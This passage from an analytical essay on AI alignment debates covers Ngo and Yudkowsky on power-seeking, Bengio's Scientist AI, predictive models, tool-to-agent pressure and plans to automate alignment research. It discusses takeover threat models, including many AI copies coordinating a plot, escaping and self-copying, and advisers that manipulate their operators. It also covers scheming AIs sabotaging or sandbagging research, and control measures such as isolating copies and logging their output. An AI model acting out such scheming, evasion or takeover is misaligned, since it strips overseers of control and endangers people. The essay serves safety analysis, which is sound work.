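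Ngo thought that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, like taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky disagreed, and Ngo accepted that this wasn't the only reason. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the conversation, suggested that differences between men and women might be relevant evidence, presumably because they would suggest an evolved drive. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power "for nonsmart reasons", but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning.

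The reasoning he has in mind is that power helps with almost any large goal, including saving the world. An AI trained only on science might never acquire the tribal instinct, but it could still work this out if it had a large goal of its own.

### What evolution selected for

Ngo also made a stronger version of the argument, which doesn't depend on scientists being harmless. Evolution selected human brains for surviving and gaining power among rivals, and hardly at all for science, whereas developers could train an AI mostly on science. Ngo concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

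In a longer statement of his case later in September 2021, Ngo imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. It might have evolved in an artificial environment where intellectual contributions determined which individuals reproduced. He claimed that this species would be superhuman at research and could make progress in new areas of science much as a chimpanzee finds its way around unfamiliar terrain. He admitted that the thought experiment was weird and might not add much.

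He supported it with a comparison of humans and chimpanzees. Humans have brains several times larger, small adaptations in attention and motivation that help them learn from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. The two species separated recently and have similar brains, so he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. In his view, chimpanzees are generally fairly intelligent, but that intelligence has never been directed at science. He thought that an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting effectively in the world about as hard as a chimpanzee finds doing science.

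Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, found that comparison unconvincing. To her, predicting the world and influencing it seemed to have much more in common than chimpanzee society and science do. Her objection is weaker for an AI that learns only physics, but it is strong for one that learns to answer questions about people and institutions, since that knowledge is most of what it would need to influence them.

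### The genomic bottleneck

Ngo's other reason for thinking that human brains suit power-seeking was that people inherit so little of their parents' knowledge, which he called the *genomic bottleneck*. Every child starts with a few drives and has to work out what to pursue and how to get it. Ngo said this made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky called that "indisputable". A neural network doesn't have this bottleneck, because developers can copy everything it has learned into its successor.

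One reader of the dialogue objected that most of the human genome does nothing, so evolution had room to store more. Another replied that unused DNA needs no upkeep, whereas natural selection has to keep weeding harmful mutations out of useful genes. Ngo thought upkeep was probably not the main obstacle. It is also hard to get knowledge from a parent's brain into the genes, and then from the genes into a child's brain. Newborn deer can walk almost at once, but that skill presumably took a very long time to evolve.

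The bottleneck therefore explains why people had to become agentic and why an AI does not have to. But developers can deliberately create the same pressure by rewarding an AI for handling unfamiliar tasks, and the market for software agents gives them a reason to do so.

### Whether the abilities come apart

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that brains are better suited to gaining power than to science. But he replied that Ngo would overestimate how far an AI could get in science alone until he knew what the two abilities had in common. The brains that chipped handaxes also built nuclear reactors. His theory was that once early humans were competing to outwit one another, evolution favoured those who could model other people. They could use the same ability to model themselves, he thought, and reflecting on their own thinking made their intelligence more general.

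Ngo's AI would have to develop in the opposite direction from humans, starting with science and moving to rivalry. If humans became general by modelling each other, an AI that learned science some other way might never go through that stage.

Yudkowsky cited John von Neumann as evidence that scientific thinking extends beyond science. Von Neumann helped found game theory, helped generalise utility theory, and worked on the first atomic bombs. He also formed opinions about politics, and Yudkowsky said he was not "some very specialized hypernerd". Yudkowsky took him as a sign that people's departures from ideal planning begin to fade at his level.

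A reader doubted that von Neumann thought of himself as an agent with a utility function. Von Neumann overate, was terrified of dying, and supposedly wrecked a car about once a year. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that people don't have to be perfect consequentialists, because whatever they achieve comes from the parts of their thinking that resemble consequentialism.

One mathematician is very little evidence, because great mathematical ability can come with or without worldly interests. Von Neumann had political influence because a government wanted his advice, which is very different from seizing power. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down a million-dollar prize and withdrew from public life.

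Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level than one at the level of a "village idiot", although he usually considers the gap between them tiny compared with the range of possible minds. Ngo asked why the gap should matter so much for science and so little elsewhere. Barnes suggested that among a billion people who vary at random, the best will be far better than the average. Ngo thought interbreeding kept human minds too similar for that, but Barnes replied that random differences in brain development could still be large.

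A remark by Carl Shulman, another participant, suggests a different explanation. He noted that a mind that makes slightly fewer errors per step could be far more productive at long chains of reasoning. If a piece of work takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, while someone who does so 99.9% of the time will succeed in about 37% of attempts.

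A small difference in care can therefore decide whether a mind can do a long task. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because care also helps outside science. Shulman's examples included strategy and persuasion as well as programming and engineering.

Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, and at many kinds of scientific research, while they were still far from fully general. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He didn't expect the same pattern for work like designing nanomachines, and there the two disagreed, so results in mathematics don't settle the question.

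### Where human decency comes from

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) offers an explanation for why scientists might lack the motive to seize power. Byrnes thinks the brain has a built-in reward, which he calls *Approval Reward*. It makes you feel good when someone paying attention to you feels good, and bad when they feel bad. It also responds to imagined approval, so people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes guesses that it operates thousands of times a day.

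He thinks it even drives most long-term planning. He argues that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is already enjoying the pride of being a person who saves, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for a reward later. People therefore seldom begin a long plan that everyone they admire would despise. A chemist who considered seizing power would imagine what her friends would think, and would probably drop the idea long before working out whether it was feasible.

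Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its successes, doesn't produce this. Byrnes expects that if you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed a robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want you to notice it following them. An AI built this way would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one into its code, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he asks what that code should be.

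Byrnes and Ngo draw nearly opposite conclusions from human instincts. Ngo thought that people without their evolved emotions and reward signals would be "much safer but not that much worse at pattern recognition". Byrnes thinks that some of those signals are what makes people safe. In a comment on his 2025 essay, Byrnes says the desire to dominate comes mainly from a social drive separate from Approval Reward, and that drive may be strong in some sociopaths whose Approval Reward is weak.

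An AI trained only on science might lack both the human drive for power and the conscience that restrains it. The missing conscience would hardly matter unless the AI had large goals, in which case it might seek power as a means to them, with nothing like a conscience to stop it. The human record can't show whether such an AI is more likely to have large goals or to lack them, because nearly all scientists have both large goals and a conscience.

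Language models complicate this because they learn by imitating people. Byrnes agrees that today's models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans, and says he can't judge whether this would last as they became more powerful. But he argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects superintelligence to rely on search and to be ruthless by default.

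One of Byrnes's readers objected that developers already train language models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and that such a model might keep human-like goals as it went beyond human knowledge. Byrnes's argument is also about superintelligence, whereas the weakest AI able to do a useful task could be a language model that still gets much of its behaviour from imitation. His argument therefore gives less reason to worry about that AI than about its successors.

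### Many copies of one researcher

Yudkowsky also doubted that human scientists are a good guide because people haven't ended the acute risk period, so he thought an AI that could end it must be more capable than they are. If people were capable enough, he told Ngo, he would be trying to "gather the smartest people left alive" to do it directly. The only decisive act he could imagine from someone barely smarter than a human was building an aligned AI, and he thought an AI would have to be fully aligned before anyone could trust it with that job.

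But people may have failed for lack of time rather than ability. The MIRI draft that Bensinger quoted gave people a substantial chance of reaching decisive nanotechnology without AI given 25 years, which makes sense only if human-level thinkers might be able to do the work.

An AI researcher could have much more time to think than a human one. Suppose developers ran 10,000 copies of a human-level researcher at ten times human speed. In two years, the longest period Yudkowsky allows, each copy would do 20 years of thinking, for a total of 200,000 years. No copy would need to be smarter than a person. The proposal to emulate the best human thinkers and have them monitor AI projects relies on the same advantage.

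Human history also suggests that many people can achieve a great deal over a long time. Byrnes points out that people have the same kind of brain as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and that over many generations they invented language, science and industry with nobody to teach them.

Copies can't speed up everything, though. If molecular factories are 60 years away, as titotal guessed, even copies that did all the thinking instantly could finish in two years only if experiments and other unavoidable waiting took up no more than two of those 60 years. Copies of one model are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so 23,000 of them might all fail at the same step. If one did succeed, somebody would still have to recognise the correct answer. Many copies would help most with work that people can divide up and check, which may include some alignment research.

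Byrnes raises a further problem in a reply to a reader. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and he thinks today's models would fail to produce new science there. To continue making progress, they would need some way of choosing which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would replace what the models had learned from people and make the whole system ruthless. This is a good reason not to leave such a system alone for a very long time, but it is a much weaker objection to a two-year project in which people decide which results to keep.

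### What copies do to the danger threshold

Large numbers and high speed would also make an unaligned AI more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A human scientist who wanted to rule the world would have to recruit followers, any of whom might go to the police. Copies of one model share its dispositions, so if one would join a plot, the others probably would too.

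The danger threshold therefore depends on how many copies are running as well as how clever each one is. A model might be passively safe with ten copies but dangerous with ten million. Copying lowers both the usefulness threshold and the danger threshold, and the usefulness threshold may not remain the lower of the two.

Developers can make a takeover harder by giving copies of an AI separate problems on separate computers and recording what they write, since the copies would have to coordinate without anyone noticing. Because the copies are similar, developers can also learn a lot about the rest by testing one thoroughly. These advantages shrink if the copies have to communicate freely to do the research, or if they escape and start copying themselves.

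MIRI doubts that AI will stay at this level for long. *The Problem* (2025) notes that evolution couldn't easily enlarge the human brain, because larger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many GPUs.

Even a few months at human level could be valuable if copies of the AI did decades of research in that time. But developers could also have the copies work on a more capable AI, and their speed would then shorten the period at human level.

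## Systems that predict or advise without acting

Some of these dangers might shrink if the AI could only give advice. In his second conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo described a planner that is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan to reach that goal. The plan would work for anyone in that situation, so the planner must have reasoned about how to achieve the goal. But it isn't trying to achieve anything in the world where it runs. Ngo thought this made it different from an AI that chooses what to say to achieve its own goals.

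Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could exist and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. Natural selection favored genetic fitness without making people explicitly care about it, and training an AI on imaginary situations might likewise make it care about more than those situations. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to real readers.

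Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if someone described the real world to the planner as its hypothetical situation. The planner would write plans that work in the real world, although nobody had changed anything inside it. He concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning" and did not depend on whether the AI cared about reality.

Soares expected some readers to object that the planner only describes a plan, while a dangerous agent carries one out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference but thought it small, because a single command could connect the planner to something that acts. He had said earlier that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people retype them into an email.

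An AI adviser can do harm by acting while it works on the problem, for instance by breaking into other computers to get more processing power, or by handing over a plan that does damage when people follow it. Taking away its ability to act makes a break-in harder but doesn't make the plan safer. Yudkowsky's DNA example is persuasive because the people retyping the sequence don't know what it will do.

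Shah thinks the human step adds more safety than this. He argues that a written plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it led. Yudkowsky replied that putting a plan in human hands adds no significant safety if the plan is powerful enough to save the world, and that weaker plans make the AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock". His example of a powerful plan was megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which nobody could check. Other kinds of advice may be much easier to check.

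### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

Ngo next supposed that developers trained the planner to give only a short outline, which would leave it little room to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He said that a program that just printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" would be perfectly safe, even though it would output a high-level plan for saving the world.

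Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He meant AIs that plan and do research better than humans can, but not the most powerful AIs possible. He compared this split to the one between moving around and thinking in humans, which evolution has separated to a significant degree even though they aren't fundamentally different kinds of action.

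Yudkowsky replied that even a 1% share would be lethal in an AI designing nanosystems. The share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought that some action would kill its operators. He also doubted that an AI's thinking would divide into the categories people use. A machine that selects outputs by how many paperclips they lead to would not distinguish between making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby, since both are outputs.

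One per cent of an AI's thinking can be a lot. An AI that did the equivalent of 20 years of thinking would spend about ten weeks on the people reading its plans. But Yudkowsky's answer was about killing operators, when Ngo had asked about influencing readers. Those ten weeks become dangerous when the AI has a reason to work against its readers, but an adviser might use them to word its instructions so that engineers don't misread them, which would harm nobody.

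Developers could give it such a reason by accident. Suppose they score each plan by whether it succeeds once people carry it out. A plan that misleads those people could then score higher than an honest plan they would refuse to follow. The AI would learn to mislead them without having any goal beyond writing plans that score well.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an adviser, Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI*, aims to remove reasons of this kind from training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only report probabilities. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025).

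It has two parts. The *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that explain the data well and are short. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts out 1,024 times less probable. The *inference machine* is a neural network that answers questions. Someone gives it a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and it estimates the probability of *Y* by averaging over the theories:

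P(*Y* given *X*) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given the data) × P(*Y* given *X* and the theory)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but a new drug has a 1% chance of harming patients under one and a 50% chance under the other. The Scientist AI should report 25.5%. An AI that settled on a single theory might report 1%, with no sign of doubt.

There are far too many theories to add up exactly, so the network learns to approximate the sum. It can train largely on examples that the world model generates. The 2025 paper compares this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but can produce any number of practice games.

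The world model learns from observations, including a great deal of human writing. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records only that somebody wrote it, and treats its truth as a separate unknown. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns what people would say, the Scientist AI should learn what is true, using what people say as evidence and allowing that they may be mistaken or lying.

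### Why its designers expect no goals to form

The designers' most important safeguard is that training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it. The Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, so training can improve its score only by changing its parameters, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning can earn more reward by changing the world. The Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard for it to pursue a plan across many answers. Each properly posed question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects.

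An honest prediction can still change events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her to win, and either of two opposite forecasts might come true if the AI published it. The designers suggest asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But if that imagined situation contradicts what the AI already knows, its probability is zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero and doesn't determine an answer.

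*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this case into a theorem, which caps the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor at *C* × *R*. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the odds of a specified harm too far, even with a filter that withholds risky answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by similar training error. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

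Those numbers are only illustrative, because the paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't measure them. *R* should be tiny because a dangerous predictor has to make many mutually consistent mistakes about safety. *C* should be modest because nothing in training rewards such mistakes. The paper describes the theorem as simple algebra once a limit on *C* is assumed, so its case depends mainly on that assumption.

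Yudkowsky's argument for premise 3 is a reason to doubt this approach. If general outcome-directed search is an efficient way to predict a complicated world, training will favour networks that contain it, even though nobody rewards harm. The authors reply that a network containing a hidden search would still have to misjudge risks consistently, which would raise its training error. Their reply works well where wrong probabilities can be detected during training. It is weaker for novel dangers, where the correct probability may be too hard to compute. They also acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which nobody could find by questioning it.

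### What it would do, and what exists

In research, the Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to tell competing theories apart, and people would run them and add the results to the data. It could also check AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Its designers also want it to help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent at all. They would use it instead of an agent for this because an agent they didn't trust might hide flaws in its advice.

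Using a predictor to check agents would do little to end the acute risk period, because a careless developer could leave the check out. The designers also say that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. As agents improve, users would need increasingly powerful predictors.

Suggesting experiments is useful to more people, but it brings back some of what the design was meant to avoid, since designing an experiment is a kind of planning. The 2025 plan trains a separate network to propose experiments and favours those that people would expect to learn most from. This is outcome-directed search, although it aims only at information. The plan warns that the network might try to tamper with the source of the information, and would have it plan as if its own computations were outside the world it was studying.

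By late 2026 the Scientist AI was still largely a design. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody had yet shown how to scale them up. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal safety argument. That argument sets requirements for the program that separates facts from people's claims, but doesn't supply a finished one. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. It gives a reason to think such a system could be safe, but no evidence of how useful it would be.

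### Asking for a paper from the future

Very capable text predictors already exist, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines a shortcut they suggest. Someone could give a language model the opening of an imaginary paper, dated some years from now, that solves the alignment problem, and have the model predict the rest.

One danger the paper identifies is that the model, when asked for future research, might predict what an AI would write instead of what a human would. It will do this if it expects AIs to be writing most research by then. If it also expects those AIs to be misaligned, the most accurate prediction could be text designed to deceive its readers. The paper therefore looks for prompts that make a human author more likely, for example by describing a future in which AI progress has stalled.

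The Scientist AI avoids this problem because people ask it whether a claim is true, not what somebody would write. But unlike a text predictor, which can produce a complete idea that nobody had thought of, its inference machine can only assess ideas that people give it.

Yudkowsky had already dismissed this kind of shortcut in 2021. He told Ngo that its supporters were trying to get fully general abilities out of a system by having it predict text about deep reasoning, and that this "doesn't actually help". A model has to work out the next line of an unwritten proof in order to predict it, just as it has to find a brilliant answer in order to predict how a brilliant strategist would answer a rival.

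He is right about the ability this takes, but that doesn't mean the model shares the strategist's aims, just as a novelist who writes a convincing murderer needn't want to kill anyone. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who follows the predicted advice is carrying out the strategist's plan.

The Scientist AI has a related problem. Its estimate of whether a plan would work is useful only after somebody has found a plan to ask about. A machine whose design depends on just 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible designs. A system that evaluated a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all, so something has to search for the promising ones.

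The 2026 paper would put any search of this kind in ordinary program code outside the predictor, where people can read it. The system as a whole would still do outcome-directed search, so it would not be a counterexample to premise 3. The design is a better answer to premise 4, since people would at least know what the system was searching for. They would still have to specify which outcomes count as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave that problem open. In 2025 they also acknowledged that asking the system for plans of action could bring back the danger that it pursues harmful subgoals.

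### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if someone built a safe adviser, other people might prefer an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen gives a commercial reason for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016): if a person has to approve and carry out every step, a competitor can move faster by removing the person.

Gwern's other reason is that even a system that only answers questions does better if it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think, which programs to run, what to look up and what to test next. A doctor who can order tests will make better diagnoses than one who can only read the patient's file. Gwern concludes that agents will beat tools at prediction as well as at action.

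Bengio's design supports part of Gwern's argument. It spends extra time on hard questions, generating explanations that might improve its estimate, so it benefits from choosing what to compute. But searching over explanations need not be more dangerous than a chess engine's search over moves. Gwern's argument gives a strong reason to expect AI systems to search over their own computations, but a weaker reason to expect them to have lasting goals about the outside world. The argument becomes more worrying when the most useful choices involve laboratories, money or other people's computers.

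It also takes very little work to turn an adviser into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, do it, add the result to the next question, and repeat. On this point they agree with Yudkowsky. They would rely on technical checks, laws and treaties to stop people from doing this. Ngo didn't assume that users would be a safeguard either. He told Shah that he expected many people to be willing to use even a narrow AI in ways that might lead to global catastrophe.

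Developers have mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. In 2021, GPT-3 continued whatever text its users typed, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that could work for days. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Scientific tools are changing in the same way. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, uses "AI Scientist" to mean an autonomous system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results. Bengio's Scientist AI, despite its similar name, would not be autonomous. Pure predictors such as AlphaFold are still valuable, but researchers now also build agents that use them, as the Virtual Lab did to design its nanobodies.

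Market demand for agents doesn't show that an adviser couldn't do the work. But premise 3 is about the first AIs able to do a sufficient task, and if companies put most of their effort into agents, the first will probably be an agent.

### What an adviser would have to do

Premise 3 would be false if an advisory system could give people what they lack to end the acute risk period, before an agent could, and without searching for ways to bring about real-world outcomes. It could plausibly do this by helping to enforce an international halt. A predictor could use electricity records, chip shipments and satellite images to estimate the probability that a data centre was secretly training a forbidden AI. Because it would be judging what was already happening, it wouldn't need to find a plan, and inspectors could visit the site to check its estimate. But this would end the acute risk period only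 if governments had already agreed to the halt and were willing to act on what the inspectors found.

Alignment research would depend less on governments agreeing in advance, but it is a harder test for a system that only predicts or advises. If human researchers can think of the right ideas and only need help telling which will work, a system that just estimates probabilities might be enough. Otherwise, the adviser would have to search for the ideas itself, and would need the ability that premise 3 describes.

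## Whether AI can do alignment research while still safe

In 2022, Jan Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its more capable successors. The term comes from software companies, which often launch the simplest version of a product that anyone would use and improve it later. Leike suspected that people might never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, and he hoped they could reach this smaller goal.

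Leike expected a fairly modest AI to be enough for alignment research. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one, so he asked how good the best of a million ideas from a future language model might be. The AI could do this research without using the open internet or acting in the world. It wouldn't have to share everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

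Leike saw one main drawback to using AI for alignment research. Alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as other AI researchers, so an AI that could help them could also help build more powerful AI, and might be more effective at that. He argued that companies would probably automate those tasks anyway.

In 2023 OpenAI adopted the plan and gave a new "Superalignment" team four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed the plan in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

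### What Carlsmith's AI researcher would do

Carlsmith demands more of the AI than Leike did, since he wants it to match top human experts at every cognitive task in alignment research. He argues that building this AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet the same standard. People might be able to build it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided. They could keep checking its work and step in when they saw a problem.

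He classifies research by how people judge it. Sometimes they can track a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where people who disagree about what a result means can run another experiment. He calls alignment work of this kind *empirical*. In *conceptual* research, people can rely only on thought and argument. His examples include theories of agency, overall strategies and safety cases. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

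Carlsmith would focus first on automating empirical research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy and futurism. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of evaluating arguments that are hard to check, study how AIs behave when nobody can grade their work, and look inside models for signs of scheming. With better methods, people could begin to trust AI with conceptual research too.

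This order works only if people can build the AI researcher without major conceptual advances, and he is "cautiously optimistic" that they can. If they needed AI to make those advances, the help would have to come from a weaker system. Otherwise the plan would depend on the AI it was supposed to produce.

One commenter on his essay thought he underestimated how much conceptual thinking ordinary science requires. The commenter had found two figures for how quickly brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the two experiments would give the same two figures. According to the commenter, one team had measured how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells and had assumed that this was the same as the reabsorption time. An AI trained only to produce results that replicate might never question that assumption.

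Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably settle the matter once somebody had raised it, which is all his definition requires. The commenter then pointed out that people can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing an idea, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. This weakens the case for automating empirical research first, because even work that people can test may go wrong in ways that nobody thinks to test.

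The plan could also fail for more practical reasons. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent research to train an AI on and few experts to grade its work. They may not do the tedious work of adapting a general model to the job. Even if they have an AI that can do the research well, they may give it too little computing power or time. Carlsmith takes these dangers very seriously and admits that he has nothing clever to say about them.

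Scheming would be harder to deal with, because an AI that secretly wanted power could sabotage its research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith suggests using AIs without long-term goals where possible, and looking for ways to detect or prevent scheming in the others. As a last resort, which he says should scare us, people could get research from an AI they suspected of scheming, but only research they could check thoroughly, and only until they had a safer AI.

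### Dangerous subjects

In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky objected that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology. He predicted that the first alignment method anyone could use in practice would be about 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics, and 2% getting it to think about one such topic without finding a strategy that kills people. An AI that did alignment research would have to spend much of its time on the topics he wanted it to avoid.

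He has since added game theory, computer security, and detailed thinking about how AIs fail to that list. He would rather have an AI study biology and look for ways to make adults more intelligent, though he expects this would probably kill everyone too.

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science. But developers already train their leading models on internet text that covers psychology, hacking and the alignment debate itself, and he thinks the extra risk of having the models work on these subjects is worth taking. His reply is reasonable for the models companies actually build, but it means giving up the kind of passive safety that comes from a model's ignorance of its situation. The model's safety must then come from limited ability, limited access or acceptable goals.

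Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that doing research could itself make an AI dangerous. Soares thinks some kinds of research require a mind to keep asking what it is really trying to do and why, and that an AI that does this may revise its goals, as a reflective person might. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train an AI "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous. Carlsmith doesn't analyse these arguments in depth, but he notes that they imply strong predictions about which kinds of science an AI can do without scheming.

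Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, came to a related view. He had expected that people could use language models for research without much danger, because the models were already useful without seeming to choose their actions by predicted results. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he explains why he now thinks this was a mistake. He applies the reasoning behind premise 3 to research. Research keeps producing new obstacles, he argues, and an AI can't overcome them without some model of why its actions lead to the intended outcome. This is a persuasive argument that the AI must search for actions that lead to an outcome, but that outcome might be a working experiment and need not concern anything outside the laboratory.

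### Whether the plan is circular

Another objection is that an AI trusted to solve alignment must already be aligned. One critic argued in an online discussion of the plan that anyone who knew how to make a powerful optimizer without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. A defender answered that an AI only just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier to align than a wildly superhuman one. The critic wasn't convinced, because nobody knows how to give a specific goal to any machine-learning system, weak or strong.

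The circularity objection succeeds if the AI doing alignment research poses the same problem as a superintelligence. Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to be more likely to scheme than a weaker AI, better at fooling tests, and harder to contain and supervise. Developers could also correct a weaker AI after it made a mistake, and might never get that chance with a superintelligence. So the plan isn't circular in principle, but it requires people to solve part of the problem before the AI can help with the rest, and nobody knows how large that part is.

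A commenter was "mildly concerned" that the discussion unintentionally shifted alignment work back and forth between what people would do before they had the AI researcher and what they would leave to it. The commenter noted that one task in alignment research is making sure all the pieces add up to a coherent plan, so an AI that performs every task must do this too. Carlsmith answered that readers could assume the AI makes and pursues coherent long-term plans, and that this would change little in his analysis.

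This concession is significant because an AI with those abilities, trained on the internet and as good as the best human researchers, would meet most of the definition of a dangerously agentic AI. It is unclear whether it could cause a global catastrophe, which depends partly on how many copies are running and what they have access to. Carlsmith's full plan therefore doesn't offer a clear example of a useful AI that is safe because it is weak.

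*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues more generally that when companies plan to have a slightly superhuman AI align a superintelligence, they admit that they don't expect to solve the problem themselves. They are then relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty. That is a good reason not to depend on the plan alone, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

### Clients who can't judge the work

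John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks outsourcing alignment research to an AI would fail even if the AI were honest and brilliant. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he expects people who try it to be in the position of a client in a comedy sketch, who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

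Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. The model writes whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague looks inside the model and finds no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The colleague is right that the model isn't lying, but its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be harder to spot than this one.

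People usually get better at delegating by noticing what went wrong and trying again. Wentworth's clients can't, because they don't know that anything has gone wrong. They would also have trouble choosing an expert, or training an AI to behave like one, because they can't tell expert work from confident nonsense. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* calls this worry, which it also attributes to Yudkowsky, "garbage-in, garbage-out".

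A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can get some value from an expert who knows more. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argued, even a researcher who had solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone. The reviewer still thought that delegation would work only for people who moved slowly and examined each proposal at length, and that a reckless company might ask its AI to approve a reckless plan.

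Wentworth's argument is strongest for conceptual research, where no experiment would expose a mistake. He expects people who understand alignment somewhat better to be somewhat better at delegating it, so he advises anyone who hopes to use AI for alignment research to study the hardest parts of the problem first.

### Whether help comes before danger

Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects AIs to help with research well before they can double the pace of AI research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also argues that an AI would find it hard to hide its abilities until it is ready to attack, because developers constantly reward AIs for impressive work and training therefore selects against holding back. He expects people to see AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology.

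The milestone in this argument is the doubling of AI research, which isn't the same as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Christiano thinks that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs would either have transformed research or have killed people "in more boring ways". The second possibility matters because an AI that does research no better than a person might still cause a catastrophe.

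A commenter on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, was also optimistic about weak AIs that improve alignment. But the commenter saw so many ways delegation could fail that getting good research out of early AIs seemed only about as important as doing alignment research directly.

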